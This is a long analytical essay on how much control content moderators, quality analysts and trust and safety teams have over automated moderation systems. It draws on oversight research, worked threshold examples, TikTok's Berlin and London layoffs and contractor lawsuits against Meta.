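# Do content moderators and safety staff control the systems they oversee?

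## Who moderates, what they can adjust, and what counts as control

Content moderation means finding material that breaks an online service's rules, removing it or making it harder to see, and acting against the accounts behind it. On large services, software does most of the finding and much of the removal. People write the rules, train the software, judge the items it cannot settle, and hear appeals. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, calls its expert teams "the architects of Meta's AI enforcement" in *Transforming content enforcement with AI*. Whether that description is fair depends on which people it refers to and which part of the system they want to change.

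### The people

Front-line reviewers decide on individual items in a queue. Many work for a contractor rather than for the service whose rules they apply. Drawing on earlier research, *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) describes a typical contract reviewer as judging hundreds of items a day, spending seconds on each, and applying complicated rules that change often.

Trust and safety teams are a service's own staff who write the rules, apply them and build them into its systems. The Trust & Safety Professional Association's *Key Functions and Roles* divides their work by function. Content policy staff write the rules, and engineers build the models and review tools. Operations teams include the reviewers or manage the contractor that employs them. Data scientists measure how much rule-breaking remains, and separate teams investigate organised abuse and deal with the police. Staff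 may never work outside their own function, so a policy writer, for example, may never work on a model. Blackwell reports the association's estimate that more than 100,000 people worldwide do this kind of work, and cites Meta's figure of 40,000 for its own "safety and security" staff.

In a newer job, investigators at AI companies read chatbot conversations that software has flagged and judge what the user might do offline. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote in a blog post that when users plan to harm others, it sends their conversations to "a small team" that can ban accounts. The journalist Noor Al-Sibai, writing in the online magazine Futurism, highlighted the post's statement that the company may call the police if reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes a further stage, a deeper investigation of cases with signs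 of serious real-world harm.

The relative sizes of these groups are changing. On 19 March 2026, Meta said it would shift content enforcement from outside vendors to its own AI systems over the next few years, PYMNTS reported in *Meta Phases Out Human Moderators as AI Detection Outpaces Teams*. Expert staff would still set policies, train and test the models, and make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts. If Meta does this, fewer people will judge individual items, and those who build and test the software will hold more of whatever control people have.

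### From upload to decision

*Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), a report by the British communications regulator Ofcom, outlines the moderation process. Ofcom wrote it after two years of discussions with six services, including Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and Bumble. The outline is simplified, and individual services may not match it exactly.

When a user uploads something, software compares it with databases of known banned material and blocks any copy. New material normally goes live within seconds, and a classifier examines it around the same time. Classifiers are models that score how likely an item or account is to break a rule. Users and outside organisations can also report material.

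In *How enforcement technology works*, Meta explains that one model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system determines whether to delete the post, demote it (show it to fewer people) or send it to a human review team. The action depends on whether the model's score passes a threshold, above which the system acts automatically or sends the item to a person. In a simple arrangement with two thresholds, the system automatically removes items that score above the upper one, queues those between the two for human review, and takes no action on those below the lower one.

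The share of removals that software makes on its own varies widely by rule and also depends on staffing. Ofcom cites figures from Pinterest, the image-sharing service, for the last quarter of 2022, when fully automated tools made 99% of its removals for spam and 3% of those for self-harm and harmful behaviour. At the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when fewer reviewers could come to work, some services let software remove more content on its own.

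Another piece of software orders the items that reach the queue. Meta's criteria include how likely an item is to break a rule, how fast it is spreading and how severe the harm would be. Meta says that under its older approach, reviewers spent too much time on mild or plainly harmless content, and many of their decisions did little to improve the technology. So the order of the queue also determines which examples the software learns from. While an item waits for review, it often stays visible, perhaps with a lower ranking. Reviewers generally see only what a classifier or a user has flagged.

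The reviewer then decides whether the item breaks the rule. If the reviewer decides it does, the platform removes it and may also penalize the account. Reviewers can escalate difficult cases to more experienced colleagues, and users can appeal. The decision may then become training data. Meta says its technology learns from thousands of human decisions and becomes more accurate.

This lets reviewers shape the classifier collectively, but none of them can steer it alone, because each verdict is one of thousands. Each verdict also records what the written rule required, whatever the reviewer thought. Suppose a reviewer is sure that an advert is a scam, but the rule demands proof that she cannot obtain. She marks it as acceptable, and her verdict helps train the next version of the classifier to accept similar adverts.

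### What someone can adjust

The table orders the changes by reach, from the narrowest to the one whose effects go furthest beyond the service. The right-hand column is only a rough guide, because companies divide the work differently.

| What changes | What the change reaches | Who usually decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One item | A single post, advert, account or conversation | Front-line reviewer or investigator |
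| The written rule | Every item of that kind, once reviewers and classifiers follow the new wording | Content policy staff |
| The threshold | Every item with a score between the old value and the new one | Engineers and product managers |
| Ranking or price | How many people see an item, or what an advertiser pays to show it | Ranking and advertising teams |
| Staffing | How many items people can judge, and how soon | Operations managers and whoever sets their budget |
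| Launch approval | Whether the public gets a product or model at all | Executives, after reviews by other staff |
| A report to outside authorities | What happens to a person away from the service | Legal and law enforcement response staff |

Some of these adjustments are harder to see than others. Services publish their main rules, but Ofcom notes that reviewers often work from more detailed internal guidelines, with definitions, exceptions and examples that may remain unpublished. A new exception in these guidelines can alter thousands of decisions while the public rule stays unchanged. Changes to ranking are even harder to observe. A post may look both harmful and popular, and how the system is calibrated determines whether it moves up or down in a given user's feed. At one or more of the services Ofcom spoke to, settling such cases can involve several expert teams.

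The adjustments also depend on one another. Lowering the threshold for human review achieves little without more reviewers to handle the extra cases, and a stricter rule does little if the classifier is still trained on decisions made under the old one. A report to the police differs from everything above it in the table because the company cannot undo its consequences, whereas a wrongly banned user can appeal and get the account back. The consequences of not reporting can be just as permanent.

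### A thousand advertisers

An invented example shows why the threshold matters. A classifier scores advertisers for fraud, and 1,000 of them fall in a score range where 88% are fraudulent. If the service bans everyone in that range, it stops 880 fraudulent advertisers but also bans 120 honest businesses, which are false positives (harmless accounts that the system treats as harmful). If it bans no one in that range, the 120 honest businesses keep their accounts, but so do the 880 fraudulent advertisers.

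Which is better depends on how bad each mistake is. Let *H* be the harm that one fraudulent advertiser does if left running, and *C* the harm of banning one honest advertiser. Banning the band prevents more harm than it causes when

880 × *H* > 120 × *C*,

that is, when one wrongful ban is less than about 7.3 times as bad as one fraud left running. More generally, if the classifier's scores are accurate probabilities and the only options are to ban or do nothing, a threshold *t* makes sense when *C*/*H* = *t*/(1 − *t*). A threshold of 50% treats the two mistakes as equally bad. A threshold of 95%, the figure that Reuters reported from internal Meta documents, would treat a wrongful ban as 19 times as bad as a fraud left running, if nothing else entered into the choice.

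Human review is a third option, but it costs money. Suppose reviewers judge both honest and fraudulent advertisers correctly 95% of the time. They would catch 836 of the 880 frauds, miss 44, and wrongly ban 6 honest businesses instead of 120. At 200 cases a day, one person could review all 1,000 in five days. That is worth the money for a single band, but a large service has many bands and many rules, and somebody has to decide which of them reviewers should spend time on.

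Now suppose the service bans automatically at 95% and sends nothing below that score to review. None of the 1,000 advertisers reaches a queue. Even a reviewer who is excellent at spotting fraud would stop none of the 880, because whoever set the threshold has already decided those cases.

### Four questions about control

Control here means being able to see what the system does, change it, have the change stand, and object without losing one's position. For any particular group of staff that comes down to four questions:

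- Can they see what the system does?
- Can they change it?
- Does their decision stand, or can someone reverse it, and must that person give reasons?
- Are they protected when they object?

These questions draw heavily on research on human oversight of AI. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions. They need causal power, which is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects, and epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the situation to tell what to do and when. They also need self-control, so that they can choose a course of action and follow it through, and fitting intentions, which means they must want to reduce the risk. Each condition comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

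Epistemic access corresponds to the question of what overseers can see, and causal power to the question of what they can change. Sterz and colleagues also warn of "pseudo-options", which only seem to give a person influence. Their examples are a stop button that does not work and a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. This is why it matters whether a decision stands. A safety team may have a formal right to flag a product, but if managers routinely set its flags aside, that right is a pseudo-option.

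They observe that an overseer who must file a report after every override may stop overriding, because letting the system run requires no explanation. Companies could easily apply this the wrong way round. If a reviewer has to justify each intervention while a manager can cancel it without explanation, the procedure favours leaving the system alone. The third question therefore asks for reasons from the person who reverses an intervention, since a duty to give reasons discourages whoever carries it from acting.

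Of the four questions, the one about protection goes beyond the four conditions. Sterz and colleagues distinguish a pseudo-option from an option that is real but unattractive. By that standard, an employee who expects to lose her job for objecting still has a real option to object. That may be right philosophically, but it doesn't help much in predicting what a few hundred employees who depend on their salaries will do over several years, so protection needs its own question.

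There is no separate question about fitting intentions, although employers can influence them. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who must find the best candidates and also guard against unfairness in the selection software, duties that can conflict. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, a 2025 study that discusses the four conditions, suggests that satisfying and motivating work makes good intentions more likely. A safety employee with a revenue target faces a conflict similar to the hiring manager's, which will usually show up in the answers to the other questions.

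*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines what happens when staff have responsibility without control. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish's main historical case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators did make serious mistakes, but in Elish's reading they knew that something was wrong and lacked the information or the authority to fix it. She writes that in aviation, where the law holds the pilot responsible for an aircraft that software mostly flies,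 "control has been effectively distributed, responsibility has not scaled accordingly".

She does not claim that this always happens. When the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, people blamed the software and its manufacturer. Her cases are also physical accidents in which an operator faces an emergency, whereas moderation is mostly slow and repetitive. The comparison still seems apt because, after a scandal, it is much easier to find the reviewer who approved a post than the meeting where the threshold was set.

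Experimental evidence is consistent with this account. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link to the crash than those who had one. These findings concern what people felt and cannot show who ought to be blamed.

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that call for such oversight and concluded that people mostly cannot provide it. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate. Judges in several American jurisdictions did overrule their risk-assessment software, but often to detain people it had recommended for release. Explaining how an algorithm reached its output did not reliably help, and sometimes made people trust wrong answers more.

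Green's second complaint, which is close to Elish's, is that human oversight lets the leaders who chose a system pass the blame to front-line staff who are "relatively powerless". After Detroit police arrested a man on a false facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

If Green is right, giving reviewers more freedom to overrule the software could make moderation worse, but the evidence is more mixed than his conclusion suggests. Sterz and colleagues point to operators who did catch errors, and Green himself cites a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of its algorithm's mistakes. More importantly, he defines human oversight as judgment when an algorithm produces a particular decision, which covers only the top row of the table. His evidence has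 little bearing on whether a team that studies error rates across a million accounts can choose a better threshold, which is a different skill. It does show that staff can have control and use it badly.

### If safety is one good among several

A serious objection is that a company has to weigh safety against other things, and no one team should decide alone. The 120 honest advertisers have businesses to run, and a fraud team will probably hear more about the 880. Ofcom describes similar trade-offs throughout moderation. Broad rules catch harmless speech along with harmful speech. Hiring more reviewers costs money, and each may prevent less harm as their numbers grow. Catching more violations can mean more wrongful removals. If every safety team had the last word on its own threshold, nobody would be responsible for the combined effect on users.

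Most of this seems right. The account by Sterz and colleagues already allows for part of it, since they say an overseer with fitting intentions tries to reduce risk while giving suitable weight to the interests of users and other stakeholders. But a conscientious safety team and a conscientious executive can weigh the same interests and still disagree, so a company needs some way to settle disagreements.

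If someone above the safety team has the final say, control means that the team has a real share in the decision. The team would know what happens just below the threshold, including that 88% of the advertisers there are frauds. It could test and propose a lower threshold, and act without asking within limits agreed in advance. An executive who turned a proposal down would have to do so by name and in writing, and the people who argued for it would keep their jobs and their access to the data. Green proposes that government agencies follow a similar process, justifying the choice of an algorithm in writing before they adopt it and giving the public a chance to review and approve it. A company's internal version would lack this public review and approval, which is a considerable weakness if the same executives write the reasons and judge them.

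Even so, putting the reason in writing would matter. An executive who leaves the 1,000 advertisers alone for the sake of fairness is claiming that one wrongful ban is more than seven times as bad as leaving one fraud running. Some people would defend that ratio, especially for small businesses that depend on advertising. If the actual reason is the income from the 1,000 accounts, the memo should list that separately, with the amount.

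## What a front-line reviewer can change: TikTok and the contract workforce

In 2025 TikTok began to replace its own moderators in Berlin and London with automated systems and contractors. Many of those moderators described their work publicly while they fought to keep their jobs. Nearly all of them were in dispute with the company, which somewhat weakens their testimony. But reviewers without a grievance have less reason to speak, and Blackwell notes that companies bind their staff with strict non-disclosure agreements.

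### The working day

*Berlin's Striking TikTok Workers Stand Up to a Tech Giant* (Zimmermann and Davies, 2025) reports that moderators like Sarah Tegge in the Berlin office watch 800 to 1,000 videos a day. Over an eight-hour shift with no breaks, that is 29 to 36 seconds per video. Tegge says most people can stand the job for three or four years.

Lynda Ouazar worked for TikTok in London for three years, first as a moderator and later checking the decisions of moderators at outside agencies. She told Elton (2026), in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, that the work meant looking at terrorist material, child sexual exploitation and self-harm. In a Sky News interview, reported by Romania's Știrile ProTV in *O fostă angajată TikTok acuză compania de hărțuire și intimidare*, she said that AI monitored her all day and that missing a target affected a moderator's bonus, pay and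 job security. She said people sometimes cried and kept working, and that the speed of the work caused mistakes that left harmful videos on the platform.

In *Why UK TikTok employees are considering legal action as whistleblowers speak out*, three whistleblowers gave Wootton-Cane a similar account of "arbitrary" targets and of workers who felt unable to take breaks if they wanted good grades. TikTok tells moderators to take breaks whenever they need them and gives them access to a psychological support service.

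Besides speed, the company checks whether reviewers apply its rules correctly. Ouazar later did this work as a Content Quality Analyst. These analysts reviewed the outsourced moderators' decisions, assessed their performance and trained them, according to *UK TikTok hit with second union-busting lawsuit in two months*, a press release from Foxglove, the non-profit that supports her legal claim. In quality checks of this kind, a second person usually reviews a sample of the same items, and the share of decisions on which the two agree becomes the reviewer's accuracy score.

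Such a score measures agreement with the written policy. Suppose, hypothetically, that an analyst rechecks 50 of a reviewer's decisions and the target is 95%. With two mistakes she scores 96%, and with three she scores 94%. Now suppose two of the videos contain weight-loss tips that the policy permits. She thinks the rule is wrong because she considers the tips dangerous for teenagers, so she deliberately removes both videos. The analyst applies the rule and marks both decisions as errors. One careless mistake would now put her below the target, and the two removals look like ordinary mistakes to her manager.

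A reviewer can still tell a team leader that a rule is bad. But if Ouazar is right that missed targets cost money, it is safer for her to keep applying the rule while somebody else considers her complaint.

### How labels become a classifier

Blackwell points out that moderation models need large volumes of labelled examples, and reviewers' verdicts can supply them. Engineers pair past verdicts with the videos they concern, and a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its scores match the verdicts as closely as possible. The engineers then test the model on verdicts left out of the training, choose a threshold and deploy the model. It then applies the pattern in those verdicts to millions of videos that no reviewer will watch.

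A rough calculation shows how little one dissenting reviewer can alter that pattern. Suppose 150 reviewers see a certain kind of borderline video equally often. The rule permits it, and 149 of them leave it up, while one removes it every time. Her verdicts are 1 in 150 of the labels for that kind of video, so a well-calibrated classifier would score it at about 0.7%. That is far below any threshold at which the system would act, even if she kept removing these videos for a year.

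If all 150 reviewers removed those videos, the score would approach 100% and the software would begin removing them by itself. But the quality analysts would mark their decisions wrong, and the engineers could discard the labels.

The test at the end of training doesn't help a reviewer who disagrees with a rule either. Engineers test the model on verdicts they held back from training, but those verdicts come from the same reviewers working under the same rule, so a model that reproduces a bad rule perfectly will get an excellent score. Showing that the rule does harm requires evidence from outside the labels, such as complaints from users or a study of what happened to them, and collecting that evidence is not part of a front-line reviewer's job.

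Labels also make the person who produces them easier to replace. Zimmermann and Davies write that TikTok recruited people from all over the world to Berlin without telling them that they would spend years training an algorithm intended to take over their work. It is hard to establish how far this is literally true. In heise online's *Berlin*, the German trade union Ver.di is reported as saying that the replacement software came from China. Nobody has published how much that software relies on the Berlin team's verdicts.

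### Berlin

In the summer of 2025 TikTok planned to dissolve its Trust and Safety department in Berlin, which moderated videos for the German-speaking countries. Ver.di called a one-day warning strike for 23 July. In a statement published in The Left Berlin's *TikTok refuses to take responsibility* (2025), it said the work would go to AI and to outside companies with significantly worse working conditions. The Guardian's *TikTok to replace trust and safety team in Germany with AI* (2025) puts the number of dismissals at 150, while Zimmermann and Davies give about 160 out of 400 staff in the city.

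The union asked for severance pay and notice periods of up to a year. StartupTalky's *TikTok Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Cutting Jobs Worldwide* quotes Kalle Kunkel, who represents Ver.di in the region, as saying that TikTok had in essence replied "We don't want to talk to you". TikTok said it aimed to "streamline workflows". A four-day strike also failed to save the department. In ZNetwork's *Workers at Germany’s TikTok Go on Strike*, a moderator named Hannah says she recognises a video glorifying eating disorders at once, whereas an AI "doesn't understand context".

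The only account of how the dispute ended is *TikTok Berlin Moderation Layoffs Finalized as Social Plan Is Set*, an undated summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, so its details call for some caution. According to the summary, about 150 people are losing their jobs. An arbitration committee set a minimum payment of €17,000 that rises with length of service, plus €3,000 for each child and €5,000 for a disability. Some workers whose right to live in Germany depends on their contract got longer notice. Ver.di ended its campaign without the collective agreement it had wanted.

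The plan also pays a bonus to anyone who gives up a lawsuit challenging their dismissal. Zimmermann and Davies reported in August 2025 that many of the staff had cases before the Berlin Labour Court. The bonus gives them a reason to settle before a judge rules.

The largest collective action by TikTok's reviewers in Germany was about the terms on which they would leave. This was understandable, since the union's members were about to lose their income. But none of the demands that Kunkel listed concerned the software. If TikTok had granted them all, the moderators would have left later and with more money, and the company would still have decided alone how far to trust the classifier.

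### London and Dublin

The London dispute is about union rights. In June 2025 TikTok said it was expanding its investment and presence in Britain. It had promised to hire hundreds more moderators, according to Foxglove's *TikTok faces first legal action over unlawful union-busting in London*. On 22 August it told workers in the London trust and safety team that it would cut hundreds of jobs. The team was due to vote a week later on whether United Tech and Allied Workers, a branch of the Communication Workers Union, should represent it.

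Two moderators sent TikTok a legal letter alleging unlawful treatment and automatic unfair dismissal, and asked for compensation and their jobs back. TikTok called the claims "baseless" and said the cuts were part of a global reorganisation. Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the House of Commons science committee, raised safety concerns, citing a "real risk to the lives of TikTok users".

Ouazar and three colleagues bring a second case. They say that in September 2025 TikTok created a team of "AI Data Operations Specialists" to replace the quality analysts and invited the analysts to apply. The new job description was almost identical except for an "AI element", although the analysts already used TikTok's AI tools. Foxglove says TikTok turned down every union member who applied, and the 11 people left without a place on the new team were all in the union. TikTok confirmed their redundancy on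 1 December. Ouazar also says that her performance rating fell from the highest grade to the lowest after she became active in the union, and that she never got a clear explanation, even after a formal complaint.

The moderators' strongest evidence is the seven days between the announcement and the vote. TikTok had already announced the closure of the Berlin department by July, so it did not devise automation in response to the London ballot, but it could still have timed the announcement around the vote. The analysts' case depends less on timing. If a tribunal accepts that the selection split exactly along union lines, TikTok will need another explanation for it.

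International Employment Lawyer's *TikTok facing second union busting lawsuit UK* (2026) reported on 2 February that the four had lodged their claim with the Employment Tribunal. Neither London case had led to a ruling by then, and the dismissed workers were still fighting when Elton wrote about them on 12 November 2026.

TikTok has meanwhile kept cutting jobs in Ireland. The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026) reported in August a net loss of about 300 jobs, after counting 320 new posts. A month later, The Irish Times' *Fresh fears for Dublin jobs as TikTok plans lay-offs* (2026) reported plans for another round. Israel (2026), in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*, describes the layoffs in Ireland and Spain as the dismantling of both companies' European moderation teams, with AI taking over and some of the work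 moving elsewhere.

### What TikTok's figures measure

TikTok's main answer to the safety worry is that automated systems already do most of the moderation. It removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them with automated detection, Elton reports. TikTok also says it removes more than 99% of harmful content before anyone reports it, and that data collected under the EU's Digital Services Act show it has the lowest error rate of the large social media platforms.

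Both percentages cover only videos that TikTok removed, so they leave out harmful videos that neither the software nor any person noticed. They also don't measure how many removals were correct. At a hypothetical error rate of 1%, the automated removals would include about 1.8 million mistakes in three months. The error rate is more relevant, but the companies report it themselves, and its usefulness depends on which decisions someone rechecked.

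Even at 97%, up to 5.6 million removals a quarter did not come from automated detection. These cases were probably harder than average, since software removes the obvious ones first.

Moderators say that the software gets such cases wrong. *Why TikTok Workers In The UK Are Taking Legal Steps*, an ABP Live article relaying the Independent's reporting, includes one moderator's claim that the AI often mistakes hand gestures for guns and stains on a wall for blood. Others say that it struggles with the coded emojis people use to get round the rules. These complaints are believable, but they don't show how often the software is wrong overall. A reviewer's queue holds the items that the software was unsure about, so she sees far more of its failures than its successes. TikTok's managers see the totals, in which a few thousand misread self-harm videos would be invisible. A fair test would take a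 random sample of all uploads, including videos that nobody had flagged, and have experienced reviewers judge them without seeing the software's decision. People like the quality analysts whose team TikTok replaced would be best placed to run that test.

### When the reviewer works for a contractor

The moderators in Berlin and London were TikTok's own employees. For a contractor's staff, the service that writes the rules is their employer's customer.

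Telus Digital, a Canadian outsourcing company, employed people in Turkey to review TikTok videos. Some are suing the company and say it fired them for trying to unionise, according to TBIJ's *TikTok workers sue employer over ‘union-busting’ firings* (2025). Telus also moderated content for Meta in Barcelona from 2018. Meta ended the contract and Telus laid off 2,062 people in 2025, under a package the main unions accepted. A minority union, FIST, asked a court on 15 September 2026 to cancel the redundancies. It alleges retaliation against the workers, more than half of whom had begun legal action over wages that varied with the language they worked in. Lawyers for Meta and Telus told the court the reasons were economic, and Meta's lawyer called its relationship with Telus "purely commercial", according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs*. The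 court gave no date for its decision.

In Kenya, 184 former Facebook moderators accuse Meta and its contractors of forced labour, union-busting and unlawful dismissal, among other things. Their case was before a Nairobi court on 19 October 2026, according to Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026). In related litigation in 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that moderators could sue Meta there even though contractors had employed them, but it did not decide whether their claims were true.

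Whatever the courts decide, the Barcelona case shows how easily contract reviewers can lose their jobs. A reviewer who thinks a rule is harmful has to persuade her own manager to raise it with the client, and the client can put 2,000 people out of work by ending one contract. Meta's plan to move enforcement from outside vendors to its own AI increases that risk.

### Letting moderators decide where a model may act

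One common proposal is to keep the reviewer and have her check the machine's suggestions. The danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a suggestion because a machine made it. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) reviewed experiments on people who make decisions with a model's advice and found the results "mixed at best". People either had too little knowledge that the model lacked or could not tell when its advice was unreliable. An experiment they cite, by Chiang and Yin, found that people relied on the model more when cases differed from its training data, which is where it did worse. That is especially discouraging for moderation, where new slang and new kinds of abuse create such cases.

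Explaining the model's reasoning does not reliably solve the problem, as Green's survey also found. Lai and colleagues instead moved the human decision earlier. In conditional delegation, as they call it, a moderator studies how a model behaves before it goes live and identifies where it can be trusted. Their version used keywords. The moderator searches for comments containing a certain word and checks which ones the model predicts are toxic. If the predictions seem sound, she adds the word to a list. Once live, the system acts only on comments that both contain a listed word and are predicted to be toxic by the model.

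In an invented example, a model flags 1,000 comments, of which 600 are toxic, so its precision (the share of flags that are correct) is 60%. Of the 200 flagged comments containing words that the moderator trusts, 180 are toxic. Restricting the model to those words raises precision to 90%, but the system then catches 180 toxic comments instead of 600.

Lai and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 240 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Some wrote rules for a model trained on comments from the community they were moderating, and others for a model trained on different data. Both groups' rules made the model more precise than it was alone. Rules combined with the community-trained model also outperformed keyword rules used without a model. Rules combined with the other model did not, so a moderator would have done better to ignore that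 model and write keyword rules. Explanations of the model's predictions helped people find good rules faster.

The participants were crowdworkers, and a professional who knows the community might do better. But the method suits comment sections better than it suits TikTok. The experiment gave little weight to toxic comments that the rules missed, on the assumption that individual comments matter little and volunteers have little time. A service looking for children at risk can't make that assumption. The experiment also used a toxicity classifier from 2022, so it doesn't show how well people could identify where a current language model is reliable.

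Before the experiment, the researchers let a version of their model report comments on a subreddit, one of Reddit's forums. The volunteer moderators asked the researchers to shut it down because it flagged too many harmless comments. So the volunteers could get rid of a classifier that made their work worse, which none of the paid reviewers in Berlin or London could do.

### A team that wrote its own rules

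Roberts, Wood and Eadon, in *We Care About the Internet; We Care About Everything*, describe a workplace where reviewers had far more say. In 2020 they interviewed 19 members of the trust and safety team, which had about 40 people, at a mid-size American chat service they call by the pseudonym FanBase. Established moderators handled 500 user reports a week, or nearly five minutes per report over a 40-hour week, compared with about half a minute per video in Berlin. The tasks differ because a report may require reading a whole conversation, but the FanBase moderators had time to do that.

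They could also choose which kinds of content to work on. They had to get a second opinion from a colleague before deleting a very large chat room. After six months, a new analyst became a specialist and started a research project. Pay averaged $90,000 a year. One specialist said, "FanBase doesn't make the rules, Trust and Safety at FanBase makes the rules."

In late 2020, for example, false claims about the American presidential election were spreading in right-wing chat rooms, and the team had no rule for them. Staff of every rank debated for an hour or two. One analyst, who described nearly the whole team as left-leaning, argued that they were going too easy on those rooms to avoid seeming biased. They reached no firm conclusion and warned some users, but the discussion became the company's first attempt at a misinformation policy. In a large contracted workforce, a reviewer who found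 the same gap would apply whatever guidance came from above.

The team had less influence on the software. Engineers sat in on moderation sessions, but a policy employee said the engineers "don't understand the issues in the same way that we do". The engineers earned more than the moderators, and some moderators found that hard to accept. Roberts and colleagues say in general terms that people validate models and step in when the models fail, but their interviews contain no case of a moderator correcting a classifier. The tools staff mention are queues of user reports, a screen showing the context of a message, and a virus checker. Roberts and colleagues also note that smaller services rely more on human judgment, so part of FanBase's autonomy may come from having less automation to control.

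The team's small size doesn't fully explain the moderators' standing at FanBase. Far-right extremists had planned a violent attack on FanBase a few years earlier, and its leaders, from the chief executive down, seem to have felt responsible. That gave the moderators more standing than a team of the same size might have elsewhere, but growth was already weakening it. One specialist remembered when ten colleagues could sit in a circle and change a rule in 20 minutes without writing anything down. Once there were 40 people, the company set up a formal policy team.

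A small in-house team probably has more control over the rules than a large contracted one, though 19 interviews at one company can't establish how much of the difference is due to size. Direct employment is not enough to give moderators control, since TikTok directly employed the moderators in its Berlin department and still dissolved it.

### The four questions, for reviewers

Front-line reviewers see more harmful material than anyone else in the company, but only what a classifier or a user has flagged. They do not normally see the threshold a video must reach for the classifier to flag it, or the videos that fell below it. A quality analyst sees somewhat more, because errors that look random in one reviewer's work form a pattern across a team.

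Front-line reviewers can change the outcome for one item, and their combined verdicts shape the next classifier. At FanBase they could also change the rule. Their decision on an item stands unless a user appeals or an analyst overturns it. European law keeps people involved in appeals by barring services from leaving them to software alone. But when a reviewer disagrees with the policy, a quality check records the disagreement as an error, and no one has to respond to it.

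Moderators who work for a contractor have the least protection, because the platform that hired the contractor can remove the whole workforce without dismissing anyone itself. The London cases will show how much a tribunal can do for direct employees, but those claims rest on the right to take part in a union. A moderator who has never joined a union and tells her manager that a threshold is hurting children would need some other law to protect her.

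## Where safety teams sit in a company, and what happened at Twitter

When a reviewer's complaint about a rule gets past her manager, it usually reaches the trust and safety team. That team writes the rules and can propose new thresholds, so it has a far better chance of changing the system than she does. Its chances depend a good deal on whom the team's boss reports to.

### Reporting lines

In *Approaches to Trust & Safety*, the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) describes two basic ways to organise safety staff. In a centralised arrangement, a single team is responsible for the rules and their enforcement, and advises product teams while they design new features. In a dispersed one, safety staff work inside each business unit and report to its head, and nobody is in charge of safety for the whole company.

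A central safety team may have its own engineers alongside its policy and operations staff, so its head can tell an engineer to retrain a classifier. A team without engineers has to ask another department. Shulruff and Menking (2026), in *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*, quote an employee they call Josh, whose team took down copies of Islamic State execution videos one at a time in about 2014 while users uploaded more. Eventually the team went to the engineers and said, "You have to build us a tool".

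The table shows who would normally make each decision, though companies vary. TSPA describes how most of these reporting lines affect a team's priorities. The entries on engineers and the row on public policy are inferences. A chief executive can overrule any of these teams.

| Where the team sits | Who sets its goals | Who controls its engineers | Who can overrule it day to day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
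| Central team under the chief executive | The head of safety, with the chief executive | The head of safety, if the team has its own | The chief executive |
| Central team under operations | The chief operating officer, alongside business targets | Often a separate engineering or product department | The chief operating officer |
| Central team under legal | The general counsel, with legal duties first | Usually a separate department | The general counsel |
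| Team under public policy | The executive who deals with governments | Usually a separate department | That executive |
| Staff spread across products | The head of each business unit | The same head | The same head |

TSPA warns that staff who report to the owner of a business unit have an incentive to go along with decisions that focus only on growth and profit. Suppose a safety specialist thinks a new messaging feature will help adults groom children. If her company disperses safety staff across business units, she has to persuade the person who set the launch date, and who probably also writes her performance review.

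A central team avoids that conflict, but TSPA says other departments may come to see it as a cost and an obstacle, and stop inviting it to discussions of new services. Its influence also depends on which executive it reports to. A head of safety who reports to the chief operating officer may lose out when safety conflicts with revenue, and one who reports to the general counsel may have little say over new products. TSPA gives no figures comparing how teams fare under each arrangement, so these are informed generalisations.

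A safety team's work also depends on the product it covers. TSPA's *The Purpose and Role of T&S Teams* gives the example of Google, whose search team removes little because the company wants to keep information accessible, while its advertising team enforces a much longer list of rules. Two safety specialists at the same company can therefore have quite different ideas of what good work is.

Some numbers come from *Technology and Trust and Safety*, a 2024 study for Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The consultancy Deloitte identified 74 suitable companies and interviewed 26 trust and safety leaders for an hour each. Six worked at large companies, which the study defines as those with more than 5,000 safety staff, including contractors. DSIT cautions that the sample does not represent the whole sector. The department also wanted ways to help British firms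 sell safety software, which may have shaped the questions.

Just over half of the leaders described a single central team. One leader whose company had a decentralised structure said it caused problems with accountability and escalation. Most of the leaders worked in a trust and safety department, and the others in legal, compliance, finance, government affairs, information security or operations. Leaders at director level or above, all of whom worked at small or medium-sized companies, said they had the final say on safety decisions except in severe cases. Leaders at large platforms consistently needed approval from senior directors, vice presidents or top executives. If that pattern holds more widely, safety leaders have the least freedom to act on the platforms where their decisions affect the most people.

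DSIT's study also found that 65% of the leaders were consulted when a product was still an idea, and 52% at the design stage. Those typically consulted just before release thought that was too late. These figures measure only consultation, and a company can consult its safety team at every stage and still launch a product the team objects to. At 58% of the companies, the trust and safety team did not handle fraud, so even a powerful head of safety might have had no say over scam advertising.

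### What staff say about their influence

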